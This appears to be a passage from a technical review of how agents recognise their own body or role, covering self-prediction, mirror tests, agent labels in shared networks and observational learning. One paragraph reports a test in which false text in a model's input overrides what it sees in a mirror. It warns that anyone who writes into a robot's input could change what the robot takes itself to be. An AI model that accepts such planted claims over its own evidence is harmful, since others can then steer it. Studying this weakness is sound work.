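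ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, comes closer to an open-ended version of the problem. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a handful of possible actions. Nobody tells the agent what the objects are, what its inputs do to them or how to complete a level (*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, 2026). Nothing changes until the agent acts, so it doesn't have to deal with background motion while it thinks, but it also can't find its body by keeping still and watching what moves anyway.

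*Schema* (2026) describes a system that works out the rules of such games and writes them as a program. Using Anthropic's model Fable 5, it cleared all 25 public games with 57% of the actions that first-time human players needed. The same model in an ordinary coding set-up cleared 14. In one game, the player moves pieces and mirror axes until the reflected shapes match a target, and the system has to identify which piece is currently active. When the researchers switched off the step that validates new hypotheses, the system changed its rule for identifying the active piece to one that predicted the current level better, but the program's agreement with the game's history so far fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. With validation, the final program reproduced 99.6% of the history. A few matching moves can support a wrong rule about what the agent controls, and checking the rule against earlier moves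 reveals the mistake.

### Learning the body by predicting it

A robot with a camera must find its body among pixels rather than in a list of candidates. In *Ego-Foresight* (Nunes, Dehban and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, a network learns which pixels belong to the robot. The method assumes that the robot's own movements are the easiest thing in the scene to predict if the network receives the robot's commands as input. This is the same principle as corollary discharge. The paper traces it to 1966 psychology research on contingency awareness. Jongwook Choi and colleagues had already applied it in 2018 to agents that play Atari video games.

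The network first turns a few camera frames into a list of numbers and splits the list in two. The larger part, s, describes the scene, and the much smaller part, b, is meant to describe the robot's body. A second network then rolls the body part forward using only the robot's planned actions:

b(t+1) = F(b(t), a(t+1))

A third network predicts the camera image from the *old* scene description and the *new* body description, b. The training error is the squared difference between this image and the real one. Since the scene description is out of date, information about anything that has moved has to come from b, which has room for little more than what the actions determine. At the start of training, both descriptions affected the predicted image about equally, but b came to affect mainly the pixels that showed the robot.

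This works only if the robot moves in varied ways. An agent pursuing reward soon settles into a few useful movements, so Nunes and colleagues began training with a period of "motor babbling", in which the robot acts at random. Babbling serves the same purpose as varying the keys, but too much of it delayed learning.

They added the method to two existing algorithms and tested them on simulated robot arms and walking or balancing bodies. With DrQ-v2, which learns a policy directly from images, performance or learning speed improved on 21 of 26 tasks and got worse on none. With TD-MPC2, which learns a model of its environment and plans with it, results improved on 8 of 10 tasks and stayed about the same on the other two. On their combined measure of speed and performance, the extended DrQ-v2 also beat SEAR, a method that gets the robot's exact outline from the simulator.

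The network learned to treat a held hammer as part of the body. Once the robot had picked the hammer up, the network predicted its motion along with the arm's. In a task with a door, it predicted that the door would stay mostly still while the arm pulled. A held hammer moves with the arm, but the door's movement differed from episode to episode. The method's advantage over the alternatives was largest in tasks with tools, and a fixed outline of the robot could not have included the hammer.

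By the same logic, the red-block robot's network might classify the block as part of the robot's body while the gripper holds it. This is harmless for control, but it means that b marks whatever currently moves with the robot's commands, which doesn't always match the robot's body.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement comes from separating self from surroundings, because any additional prediction task can help a network learn useful features from images. Two results suggest that the separation matters. The method did better overall than CURL, which also trains on an additional task but doesn't distinguish the robot from the scene. Enlarging b also made results worse, presumably because it left room for other things, though Nunes and colleagues tested this on only one task.

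### A viewpoint as a self-tag

Designers can also spare an agent the search altogether. An allocentric view shows the world in a fixed frame, like the ceiling camera above the two block-fetching robots. An egocentric view is centred on one agent and usually turns with it. To convert an object's position from the first to the second, one computes

x(ego) = R(−φ) × (x(object) − x(self))

where φ is the direction the agent faces and R is a rotation. The calculation can't begin without x(self), so whoever supplies an egocentric view has already decided which body is the agent's. In the view itself, that body is always in the same place. This is a self-tag that the network never has to learn, and it also makes two robots' inputs differ even when both views come from the same ceiling image.

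*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) trained agents to play Coins, a game in which two players of different colours share a room with coins in both colours. Collecting any coin earns a player one point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two. The agents had an egocentric view of the room, while the people who later played with them had an allocentric one. The colours were new in each training episode, so an agent could not memorize its own. Agents rewarded only for their own points never learned to leave the other player's coins alone. Agents whose reward also took the other player's points into account did learn this, which required them to identify their own colour in each game.

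An egocentric view has drawbacks too. To judge what another agent can see, an agent has to undo its own conversion and redo the calculation with the other agent's position and direction. And a camera on the front of a body generally doesn't show that body.

### Mirrors

Pablo Lanillos and colleagues placed a robot in front of either a mirror or an identical robot, as Nunes and colleagues describe. The robot had learned to predict how its view should change as it moved, and it compared its prediction with the image to decide whether it was looking at itself. Engineers designed that robot for this task. In *MIRROR on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) asked whether general-purpose vision-language models, which take in images and text, can do something similar without special training.

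The task was the mirror test described earlier, in which an agent has to choose the cube that matches the colour of its own reflected body. Nothing labelled the mirror as a mirror. Besides this basic condition there were four variations:

- The room has no mirror, so the model has no way of finding out its colour.
- The mirror is there, but a sentence in the text input gives the wrong colour.
- One to six other agents share the room and also appear in the mirror.
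- Clutter partly hides the mirror, and the model states its colour instead of choosing a cube.

The table gives the share of episodes in which each model ended with the right colour.

| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False text | Other agents | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Gemma4 26B | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
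| Gemma4 31B | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The scores are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests 21 episodes per cell. Most have a standard error of about 0.1, so small differences mean little. Removing the mirror clearly lowered most models' scores, so those models were using it. But a model could look at the mirror and still fail. Ministral had it in view in 86% of the basic episodes and almost never chose the right cube.

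Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the best score with a mirror, but its score without one is puzzling. In the episodes where it had no evidence, it always named a colour for itself and chose correctly about half the time. Some of its 0.91 score may therefore come from guesses or from regularities in the rooms. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nearly the same with and without the mirror.

False text lowered Claude's score the most, from 0.91 to 0.14, even though the mirror came into view in every episode. GPT 5.1's score did not change. Gemini 2.5 Flash named its true colour at some point in 95% of these episodes but went to the right cube in only 33%. Part of that gap may be an artefact, since a model that names several colours gets credit if one is right, but the gap still suggests that a model can describe itself correctly and act on the wrong description.

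A model that trusts the text hasn't necessarily failed to recognize itself. Statements about an agent's body in its instructions normally come from the people who built it and are normally true. Anderson and Perlis's robot also depended on a link its engineers built in. The condition mainly measures which source a model believes when the two disagree. This matters for a deployed robot because, if it believes the text, anyone who can write into its input could change what it takes itself to be.

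The condition with other agents was supposed to require contingency detection, in which the model moves and sees which reflection moves with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Ministral did better in this condition than alone with the mirror, even though the task should be harder. The other agents could have the same colour as the model's own body, so a model that mistook one of them for itself could still pick the right cube. Ziliotto and colleagues recorded whether the mirror came into view and which colours the models named, but not whether a model made any test movements. The scores therefore don't show whether any model found itself by moving. The tests date from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

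### Events the agent causes but cannot see

An agent that knows which body is its own may still not know what that body has done. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) describes a small game in which this matters. Two agents each have a locked door, and they share one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn a further 1 if both doors open within 150 steps. To earn the shared reward, whoever uses the key first has to drop it for the other. Each agent has an egocentric view of only nine squares, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there or never touched it. Malenfant and Richards call the dropped key a hidden gift.

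Malenfant and Richards trained nine learning algorithms on the game, several of them designed for teams. After training, all nine earned the shared reward less often than agents that acted at random. Some learned to open their own door and keep the key, while others lost even that ability. Malenfant and Richards then gave the agents in four of the algorithms two more inputs, which showed whether their door was open and whether they held the key. All four still did worse than chance.

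Next they added the agent's own last action to its input. All the networks had a memory, so an agent could now remember dropping the key and connect that with the later shared reward. Plain policy-gradient agents, which make an action more likely when more reward follows it, now opened both doors far more often than chance, though their success varied widely. The other three algorithms still failed.

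The input that made the difference is the agent's own action, the a(t) in Murphy's update rule for an agent's memory. Malenfant and Richards suggest that agents without this input failed because they did not know whether they had dropped the key. This can't be the whole explanation, because an agent in the previous experiment could have inferred the drop from the input for holding the key, which switches off when the agent drops it. The policy-gradient agents had that input and a memory, and they still failed. Giving the agent its action directly seems to have made the link between the drop and the later reward easier to learn, even though the agent could already have inferred the action.

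Part of the remaining difficulty is that the value of dropping the key depends on a partner who is still learning to use it. Malenfant and Richards derived a correction to the learning rule that accounts for the partner's learning. In the most stable version, each agent uses no information about its partner and substitutes its own policy for the partner's, on the grounds that the best policy is the same for both. This requires the designer to split the reward into an individual part and a shared part.

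## How does one network shared by several agents know which of them it is acting for?

An agent can find its body by acting and watching what moves. But with parameter sharing, one network acts for a whole team, so it has no single body to find, and it can't tell two agents apart when they have the same observation. Engineers therefore often add an agent indicator, an extra input that identifies the agent the network is currently acting for.

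Sharing a network has large practical advantages because every agent's experience trains the same weights and a bigger team does not need a bigger network. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) simulated a warehouse in which each robot earns a reward only for delivering shelves of its own colour. With 16 robots, separate networks reached a total return of 0.33, while one shared network with an agent indicator averaged 21.30, though its results varied widely between runs. Shared weights let every robot learn from all successful deliveries, which are rare early in training. In another task with 200 agents, separate networks needed too much computation to train.

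### Two agents, two doors

Suppose two agents stand in the same hallway, see exactly the same thing and have to go through different doors. They share a network with no agent indicator, and it picks the first door with probability p. The agents choose independently, so the probability that they take different doors is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p) = ½ − 2(p − ½)²

The agents' chance of success is at most ½, which they reach when p = ½. If the network always picks the same door, they never succeed. A larger network or longer training can't raise the limit, because it holds for every value of p. With a label, the network can pick the first door for agent 1 and the second for agent 2, so the agents always succeed.

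Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, prove the corresponding limit for a game in which a clash still pays half the full reward. The best average is then ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, extend the argument to N agents and K doors. If all agents draw from the same distribution, they all choose different doors with probability at most

(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

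For five agents and five doors, this is less than 4%.

Agents can overcome the limit if each remembers its own actions. Once two agents have chosen different doors by chance, each can return to the door it chose before, so its memory of that choice distinguishes it from the other agent. A shared record of everyone's actions doesn't help, because neither agent can tell which entry is its own.

### What a label adds to the network

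Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that one labelled policy can be optimal for every agent in a team. Attaching the label i to each observation o ensures that no two agents ever have the same input. If πᵢ is the best policy for agent i, the shared policy can then simply look it up:

π(a | o, i) = πᵢ(a | o)

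This shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that training will find it. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) makes a similar point about tasks with several phases. One policy given a phase label can represent the same behaviour as a set of separate policies, so any difference in performance comes from learning.

The most common indicator is a one-hot label, a list with one entry per agent, in which the current agent's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. Kim and Sung (2023), in *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out how little it changes. The first layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function f. With observation o and one-hot label e(i), the result is

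h = f(W o + U e(i) + b) = f(W o + b + uᵢ)

Multiplying U by the label selects column i of U, written uᵢ, so the label only adds an agent-specific bias vector to the first layer. The weights W that process the observation, and all the later layers, are the same for every agent.

The two block-fetching robots are a case where this is too weak. Let x be 1 when the red block is on the left and the blue one on the right, and −1 when they are swapped. Suppose the network has a single layer, and robot i goes left when the score w x + uᵢ is positive, where w is a shared weight and uᵢ is the robot's own bias. The red-block robot needs a positive score at x = 1 and a negative one at x = −1, so w must be positive. The blue-block robot needs the opposite scores, so w must be negative. Because the robots share w, no choice of biases can make both of them always go to their own blocks.

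A network with a hidden layer can solve this problem. If f sets negative numbers to zero, a large negative bias switches a hidden unit off. Four hidden units are enough: two that respond to x only when the network is acting for the red-block robot, and two that respond only when it is acting for the other robot. But the network has to learn to use the label this way while both robots' errors are changing the same weights.

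### Why labelled networks still struggle

Christianos and colleagues tested labels in a task where each agent had to reach the landmark of its own colour without being able to see that colour. Returns are negative, and values closer to zero are better. With 30 agents and five unevenly distributed colours, adding labels to a shared network improved the return from −1,339 to −722, but separate networks reached −388.

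Kim and Sung attribute such gaps to limited capacity to represent different behaviours. To test this explanation, Christianos and colleagues widened the labelled network so that it had more weights when there were more colours. It still failed to learn the task properly, which suggests that the agents were interfering with one another's learning.

Tessera and colleagues measured this interference directly. They used one game in which agents should all choose different actions and another in which they should all choose the same one. After each round, every agent saw the actions that all the agents had chosen. The table gives the average reward per agent, out of a maximum of 1.

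| Agents | Should differ: separate networks | Should differ: shared, no label | Should differ: shared, label | Should match: separate networks | Should match: shared, no label | Should match: shared, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

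When k agents choose the same action in the first game, each receives 1/k. Without a label, the agents scored what they would get if they all chose the same action every time. A label roughly doubled the score of 16 agents, but they still did far worse than agents with separate networks. In the second game, the label lowered the score because it let the agents act differently when they should have acted alike.

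In a one-shot version of the first game, where there is nothing to observe, labelled agents did almost perfectly even in large teams. In the repeated version, a network that received only the label did better than one that received both the label and the observation. Each agent's experience produces a gradient, the direction in which it would change the shared weights. Different agents' gradients partly opposed each other when the network received both inputs, but were nearly independent when it received only the label. Most tasks can't be solved without observations, but the experiment shows that the problem lies in how training combines the two inputs.

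### Labels for images

When the observation is an image, the designer has to decide how to mark it. Terry and colleagues compared four ways of doing so with using no mark at all:

- an extra image layer with a checkerboard pattern that differs between types of agent
- an extra layer that is all black or all white
- an extra layer that repeats the image for one type of agent and contains its negative for the other
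- the image or its negative in place of the original

A black or white layer does much the same as a one-hot label, since it adds a constant to the first layer's output everywhere except near the edges. A negative does more. Suppose the first layer applies weights A to the original image x and weights B to the extra layer. An agent whose extra layer repeats the image gets (A + B)x, while an agent whose extra layer is a negative gets

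A x + B(1 − x) = (A − B)x + a constant

The two types of agent thus respond to the image with different effective weights, which a one-hot label can't achieve in the first layer.

No indicator did best in every game. In a game where bankers and prospectors collect gold together, the three best set-ups all used black or white layers and scored between 29 and 40, while the best set-up with a negative scored 12. In Pong, a negative as an extra layer scored highest, but its average of −18.5 was barely better than losing every point. In a maze game with two identical players, six of the ten best set-ups used no indicator. Terry and colleagues recommend negatives as a starting point because they did adequately across the games. But they tuned the indicator together with many other training settings, so the rankings don't isolate its effect.

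### Giving agents different parts of the network

Selective parameter sharing, the method that Christianos and colleagues propose, avoids some of the interference by giving each group of similar agents its own network. It has to find the groups before the agents learn their tasks, which it does in three steps:

1. The agents act at random. One network turns each agent's label into a short code z. Another receives z together with the agent's observation and action, and predicts its next observation and reward.
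2. The code is the only route by which information about the agent's identity can reach the prediction. It therefore comes to describe how that agent's body, sensors or rewards differ from those of others.
3. A standard clustering algorithm groups agents with similar codes, and each group trains one shared network.

The groups matched the agents' true types in every environment, even when the agents could not observe their own type. In the task with 30 agents and five colours, the grouping method scored −379, about the same as separate networks. In the warehouse with 16 robots, it scored 32.27, against 21.30 for the labelled network. Allowing too many groups did little harm, but allowing too few lowered the returns.

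The method does not solve the two-door problem, though. The two agents have the same body and the same reward, so the method gives them similar codes and puts them in the same group. Without a further label, their chance of success is again at most one half. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for agents that are identical but should take different roles.

Kim and Sung give each agent its own part of a single network by switching off a fixed, random selection of neurons for each agent before training starts. Agents that share a neuron train it together, while a neuron that only one agent uses can specialise. The agent's mask, the list of neurons left on, works as a self-tag throughout the network, not only in the first layer. In a food-gathering task, the method used 76,000 weights, the same as plain sharing, while selective parameter sharing with three groups used 229,000.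 Kim and Sung's method also scored higher than plain sharing, one-hot labels and selective sharing on the team tasks they tested. The advantage disappeared when all agents used the same reduced network, so it did not come simply from switching neurons off.

Random masks are assigned without regard to which agents are alike. *Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2023) combines the two ideas by grouping agents by their learned codes and giving each group a mask derived from its average code. For 30 agents of three types, separate networks need 30 times as many weights as one shared network, and selective sharing needs three times as many, but this method needs no extra weights during training. It performed nearly as well as separate networks on the coloured-landmark task and did best on the food-gathering task.

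### Rewarding agents for being recognisable

Another approach changes what the agents are trained to do. Jiang and Lu (2020), in *The Emergence of Individuality*, train a classifier to guess from an observation which agent made it. Each agent's reward then becomes

r + α p(i | oᵢ)

where r is the team's reward, p(i | oᵢ) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct agent, and α sets the size of the bonus. An agent that happens to visit one part of the world more than its teammates becomes easier to recognise there, so it earns a larger bonus for going back. As the agents' habits diverge, the classifier becomes more accurate, which strengthens the bonus further.

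If the agents start out behaving alike, there is little difference to amplify, so Jiang and Lu add two terms to the classifier's training objective. One makes its predictions similar for observations close together on the same agent's path, and the other makes its predictions more confident.

In a test of the method, four agents started in the middle of a maze and had to eat dots in four rooms. The team learned only at the end of an episode how many dots it had eaten. With an ordinary learning method, three of the agents tended to go to the same room. With the bonus and both extra terms, each agent went to a different room and the team achieved its highest reward.

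These agents had separate networks, so the experiment is about how a division of labour arises rather than how a shared network distinguishes between its agents. In the two-door game, both agents see the same thing in the hallway, so the classifier could tell them apart only after they had gone through different doors. The bonus can reward a split once it happens, but agents sharing a network that receives no agent label still can't choose different doors on purpose.

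### Generating each agent's weights

More recent methods let the label change the weights themselves. HyperMARL, the system built by Tessera and colleagues, uses a hypernetwork, which is a network whose output is the weights of another network. It turns a description of agent i, either a one-hot label or a learned list of numbers, into that agent's complete policy network. The first layer then computes

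f(Wᵢ o + bᵢ)

so both the weights and the bias depend on the agent. In the block example, the hypernetwork can simply give one robot w = 1 and the other w = −1. The observation goes only into the generated network. During training, the method averages each agent's learning signal over many observations before turning it into a change in the shared hypernetwork, which reduces the interference between agents.

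Tessera and colleagues compared HyperMARL with six other methods in 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents. When four agents had to collect different pieces of food, HyperMARL matched separate networks, while labelled sharing did worse even with an equal number of weights. In a simulated humanoid whose 17 joints were separate agents, it was the only method with a shared policy network that learned stably. It also did about as well as ordinary sharing in battles where units should behave alike. Performance fell in both tasks the researchers checked when they fed the observation into the hypernetwork along with the label, which is good evidence that separating the two inputs matters. The main drawback is that the hypernetwork needs more weights than separate networks or labelled sharing when the team is small.

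Other work varies what the agents share. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) generates weights from descriptions of what each robot can do, rather than from an arbitrary identity number. Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, split each weight matrix into a set of directions and a list of strengths:

Wᵢ = U × diag(mᵢ × s) × Vᵀ

All agents share the directions U and V and the strengths s, but each agent learns its own mask mᵢ, which scales the strengths. Kim and colleagues report results competitive with other sharing methods while using fewer computing resources.

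Engineers now face the same choice when they train teams of language models. *UnityMAS-O* (2026) describes training software in which roles can share all, some or none of their weights. The software records each role's identity even when they share everything, so it can still compute a separate reward for each. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), one model searched for information and another generated answers. A shared set of trainable weights did slightly better early on, but separate sets overtook it and the gap kept growing. This fits the trade-off described in *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?*, where splitting a policy helps if the gains from specialising exceed the losses from having less data for each part and handing over between parts.

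### Language models with a public role

A team of language models can also divide its work without further training. In September 2026, Yuan and colleagues tested this with copies of one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, that could not send each other messages. The copies' prompts differed only in one line, which gave a public role such as "Leader" or "Follower".

Their main test, DivvyBench, gives two agents ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. The agents choose at the same time. A competitive target counts only if exactly one agent picks it, and a cooperative target counts only if both do. Some episodes include both kinds of target. The team succeeds only if it takes all eight targets.

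Role labels alone did not stop the agents from choosing the same target, as the word "Leader" does not indicate which ball the leader should take. At temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely output, the agents failed every competitive episode, with or without labels. Both agents picked the most obvious target, clashed, revised their choice in the same way and clashed again.

Theory of Scene adds instructions for turning the label into a share of the work. Before acting, each agent writes down whether the scene and its role already divide the work, and then whether each target needs the whole team, should go to one agent, or has stages that agents should complete in turn. If the agents have to divide the targets, each puts them in an order and takes its role's share. Since the agents are copies looking at the same scene, they usually choose the same order.

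The table compares the percentage of successful episodes for this method and two others. ReAct has each agent reason about the scene and take the most useful action. The theory-of-mind method has each agent predict the other's next choice and respond to it.

| Method | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 40.7 | 96.7 | 56.7 |
| Theory of mind | 72.7 | 86.7 | 54.0 |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 |

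The theory-of-mind agents predicted their partner's choice correctly over 90% of the time on cooperative targets, but about 30% on competitive ones. An agent that predicts a copy of itself mostly repeats its own reasoning, which helps when both should make the same choice but not when they should choose differently.

Yuan and colleagues then kept the Theory of Scene instructions and changed only the agents' labels. At temperature 0, agents with identical descriptions succeeded in 0.7% of competitive episodes. Agents labeled "A0" and "A1" succeeded in 92.7%, and agents labeled "Leader" and "Follower" in 100%. In all three conditions, the agents succeeded in every cooperative episode. At the higher temperatures tested, agents with identical descriptions never got above 12.7%, so adding randomness did not replace the labels. Both pairs of labels distinguish the agents equally well in principle,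 so the advantage of "Leader" and "Follower" probably comes from what the model has learned about those words.

Accidental differences between the agents' inputs can also act as labels. When one agent saw the list of targets in reverse order, ReAct's competitive success rose to 94.7% and its cooperative success fell to zero, because each agent tended to start at the top of its own list. Theory of Scene still reached 99.3% and 93.3%, often by sorting the targets by name, which gives both agents the same order.

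The method also did well in two established tests. In GovSim, five agents harvest from a shared resource that collapses if they take too much. Theory of Scene agents gained 400 units on average, compared with 207 for the theory-of-mind method and 342 for the best alternative. In the cooking game Overcooked, pairs served 3.67 dishes per episode, against 3.13 for the best alternative. However, the instructions already tell agents to order the targets and split them by role, so the agents are applying a given division of labour to new scenes rather than inventing one. The public role is still what lets identical copies take different parts.

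### Identity, role and goal labels

An identity label such as "robot 2" only identifies an agent. A role label such as "door-holder" specifies a part in a joint task, and a goal label such as "fetch red" specifies the result that earns the reward. Chat templates instead use role labels to mark who produced each message.

Whether a label gives an agent's identity or its goal affects what a network has to learn. In the task with 30 agents and five colours, a network with identity labels must learn from rewards which colour each of the 30 labels stands for. With a goal label that states the colour, it would have only five cases to learn, and a new agent could join without further training. The labels "Leader" and "Follower" in DivvyBench don't assign targets, so they work only as identity labels until the agents have a rule for dividing the work, which turns them into role labels.

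The labels a network uses to tell agents apart can also come to carry some information about their goals. HyperMARL learns a list of numbers for each agent, and these lists all start at a distance of 1 from each other. The average distance fell to 0.88 when four agents had the same goal and stayed at about 1.01 when they had different goals. Even agents with the same goal still had widely different lists.

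A high score doesn't show whether a network uses its label or recognises the agent some other way. In a StarCraft battle, the codes learned by Christianos and colleagues' method varied between units of the same type, apparently because those units started in different places. A shared network could use such differences to identify the agent it is acting for and ignore the label it was given.

Swapping labels after training would test this. Suppose an experimenter swaps the labels of a red agent and a green agent in the coloured-landmark task without changing their positions, observations or rewards. If each agent now heads for the other's landmark, the network ties the task to the label. If their behaviour doesn't change, the network must be relying on something else, such as their starting positions.

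In the two-door game, an experimenter can test whether the network relies on the labels by giving both agents the same one. If it does, it should send both agents through the same door. Exchanging the labels would not change the score, because the agents would exchange doors and still succeed. If a network receives both an identity label and a goal label, swapping one at a time would show which of them determines what it treats as the agent's own task.

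## How can an agent learn from watching another without taking over the other's task?

A shared network needs a label that identifies which agent it is acting for. An agent with its own network and reward does not need this label, but it still has to decide what to learn from the other agents it sees. If the red-block robot watches the blue-block robot open a stiff door, it should learn how the door opens without learning to fetch the blue block.

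### Two ways to use a demonstration

Pure imitation trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's actions without using the learner's own reward. Unless the policy's input includes the goal, a robot assigned to fetch a red block that clones one fetching a blue block will learn to fetch the blue block, and will do so more reliably as its imitation improves. Hidden confounders can mislead the learner even when the two robots share a task.

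The alternative is ordinary reinforcement learning with an expert in view. The learner still maximizes its own expected reward, but its policy has an extra input:

π(a | s(own), s(other))

Here s(own) is the part of the world that the learner can affect, and s(other) is what it sees of the other agent. The learner can follow the other agent, ignore it or do the opposite, whichever earns it more reward. Borsa, Heess and colleagues (2019) point out in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* that adding s(other) can't lower the best achievable reward, because a policy that ignores it is always available. This holds for the best policy, which training may not find.

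### Following a teacher to a hidden goal

Borsa and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning alone is enough for an agent to learn from watching another. Their learner had no component for modelling other agents and got no reward for imitation. The teacher was simply part of what it observed.

The simplest environment had two rooms with a goal in one of their eight corners, chosen at random for each episode. The teacher always knew where the goal was and walked straight to it, then reappeared somewhere else and walked to it again. The teacher did not affect the learner's final performance or speed of learning when the learner could also see the goal. When the goal was hidden from the learner, the best it could do alone was visit the corners in turn, but with a teacher it learned to reach the goal in far fewer steps.

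In a harder version, the learner saw only a room-sized area around itself, so it had to keep the teacher in sight. It learned to find the teacher, stay close and follow it to the goal. This also worked in a nine-room layout it had never seen. But when Borsa and colleagues took the teacher away, the learner went only to goals it could already see and otherwise waited in its starting room. They removed this dependence by hiding the teacher with a probability that rose in steps from 0.25 to 1.

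When Borsa and colleagues gave the learner four diagonal moves that the teacher lacked, the learner used them more than half the time. It had learned to use the teacher as evidence of where to go rather than simply copy its movements.

### Why seeing an expert may not be enough

When rewards are rare, plain reinforcement learning can fail to learn anything from an expert. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why. A policy-gradient method changes the network's weights in the direction

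Σ ∇ log π(a(t) | s(t)) × R(t)

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode and R(t) is the reward the learner collects after step t. If the learner earns nothing in an episode, every term is zero. It may have watched an expert open a difficult door, but its policy doesn't change.

Ndousse and colleagues added a second training objective, predicting the next image from the current one and the learner's own action. When an expert moves unexpectedly, the prediction is wrong, and the network has to represent the expert's behaviour to reduce the error. This objective does not train the learner to copy the expert.

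The test used a grid with three identical-looking goal tiles. An agent earned 1 point for each tile visited in the correct order and lost 1.5 for a wrong one. Agents trained alone learned to stop after the first tile, which always earned a point, and so did plain reinforcement learners trained alongside experts. With the prediction objective, learners eventually outscored the experts in most of the five runs. Those learners waited while the expert incurred the penalties for finding the order, then followed the same order.

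Imitation learners did worse than the reinforcement learners, although they had direct access to the experts' observations and actions. In three new environments, they scored below the experts they had copied, while the reinforcement learners could take cues from whichever new expert was present. But the reinforcement learners, like the learner in the rooms, could become dependent on experts. One recovered its ability to work alone after Ndousse and colleagues made three quarters of its training episodes solitary.

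### The cultural transmission agent

A team at DeepMind made a three-dimensional version of the same game in which the agent also had to remember what it was shown. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes the agent, as does the journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023). The team uses "cultural transmission" to mean that an agent improves when it sees a demonstration and keeps the improvement after the demonstrator has gone.

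In their environment, GoalCycle3D, players cross bumpy ground with obstacles to reach coloured spheres. Each episode has a hidden circular order, which players may follow in either direction. The first sphere a player enters pays 1 point, each correct one after that pays another, and a wrong one costs a point. With n spheres, a player who picks an order at random is right with probability

2 / (n − 1)!

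which is 1/3 for four spheres and 1/12 for five. The training set-up has five ingredients:

- The agent's network has a memory, so what it sees now can affect what it does later.
- A hard-coded expert bot knows the correct order and visits the spheres in that order.
- Expert dropout hides the bot from the agent's sensors for parts of an episode. At each step the bot switches between visible and hidden with a set probability. An agent that only follows earns nothing during the gaps.
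- An attention loss trains the network to predict where the bot is relative to the agent. The true position serves only as a training target, so the finished agent never receives it.
- Automatic domain randomisation widens the range of worlds as the agent improves. It varies their size, bumpiness and obstacles, as well as the bot's speed and dropout.

To measure transmission, Bhoopchand and colleagues compare the agent's score with the bot present throughout (A_full), for the first half only (A_half) and not at all (A_solo), relative to the bot's own score E:

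CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) / E

An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing has A_full = E, A_half = E/2 and A_solo = 0, so it gets ½ + ¼ = 0.75. One that also remembers perfectly gets 1. An agent that needs no help gets 0, because the bot adds nothing to its score.

When an agent was trained without domain randomisation in a small, empty world with four spheres, the measure passed through all of these values. The agent first learned to move around, then to follow the bot (0.75), then to remember the route (close to 1). The measure then fell back towards 0 while the score kept rising. By then the agent was trying out orders for itself and, once it found the right one, followed it more efficiently than the bot did. An agent trained without a bot never learned to do this. Domain randomisation keeps the agent from reaching this independent stage, because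 it supplies harder worlds as soon as the agent copes with the current ones.

Bhoopchand and colleagues then removed the ingredients one at a time, with ten training runs for each version. Without the bot, the agent learned to avoid the spheres. Without memory, it scored nothing. Without the attention loss, it ignored the bot and also scored nothing. Without dropout, it followed the bot but could not continue alone. In complex worlds, agents trained without the gradual increase in difficulty did much worse.

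### Recall, generalisation and fidelity

In the recall test, the bot was present for 900 steps and then left permanently. The full agent kept visiting the spheres correctly for several more periods of 900 steps, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. It could also learn from recordings of a human player, but these all came from one member of the research team.

The agent coped with most worlds somewhat larger or rougher than any in training. In games with six spheres and a tangled route, it could still follow the demonstrator bot but could no longer remember the route reliably. According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the agent could work out and recall the route until random noise made up more than 30% of the bot's movement, and at 50% noise it could still succeed by following the bot.

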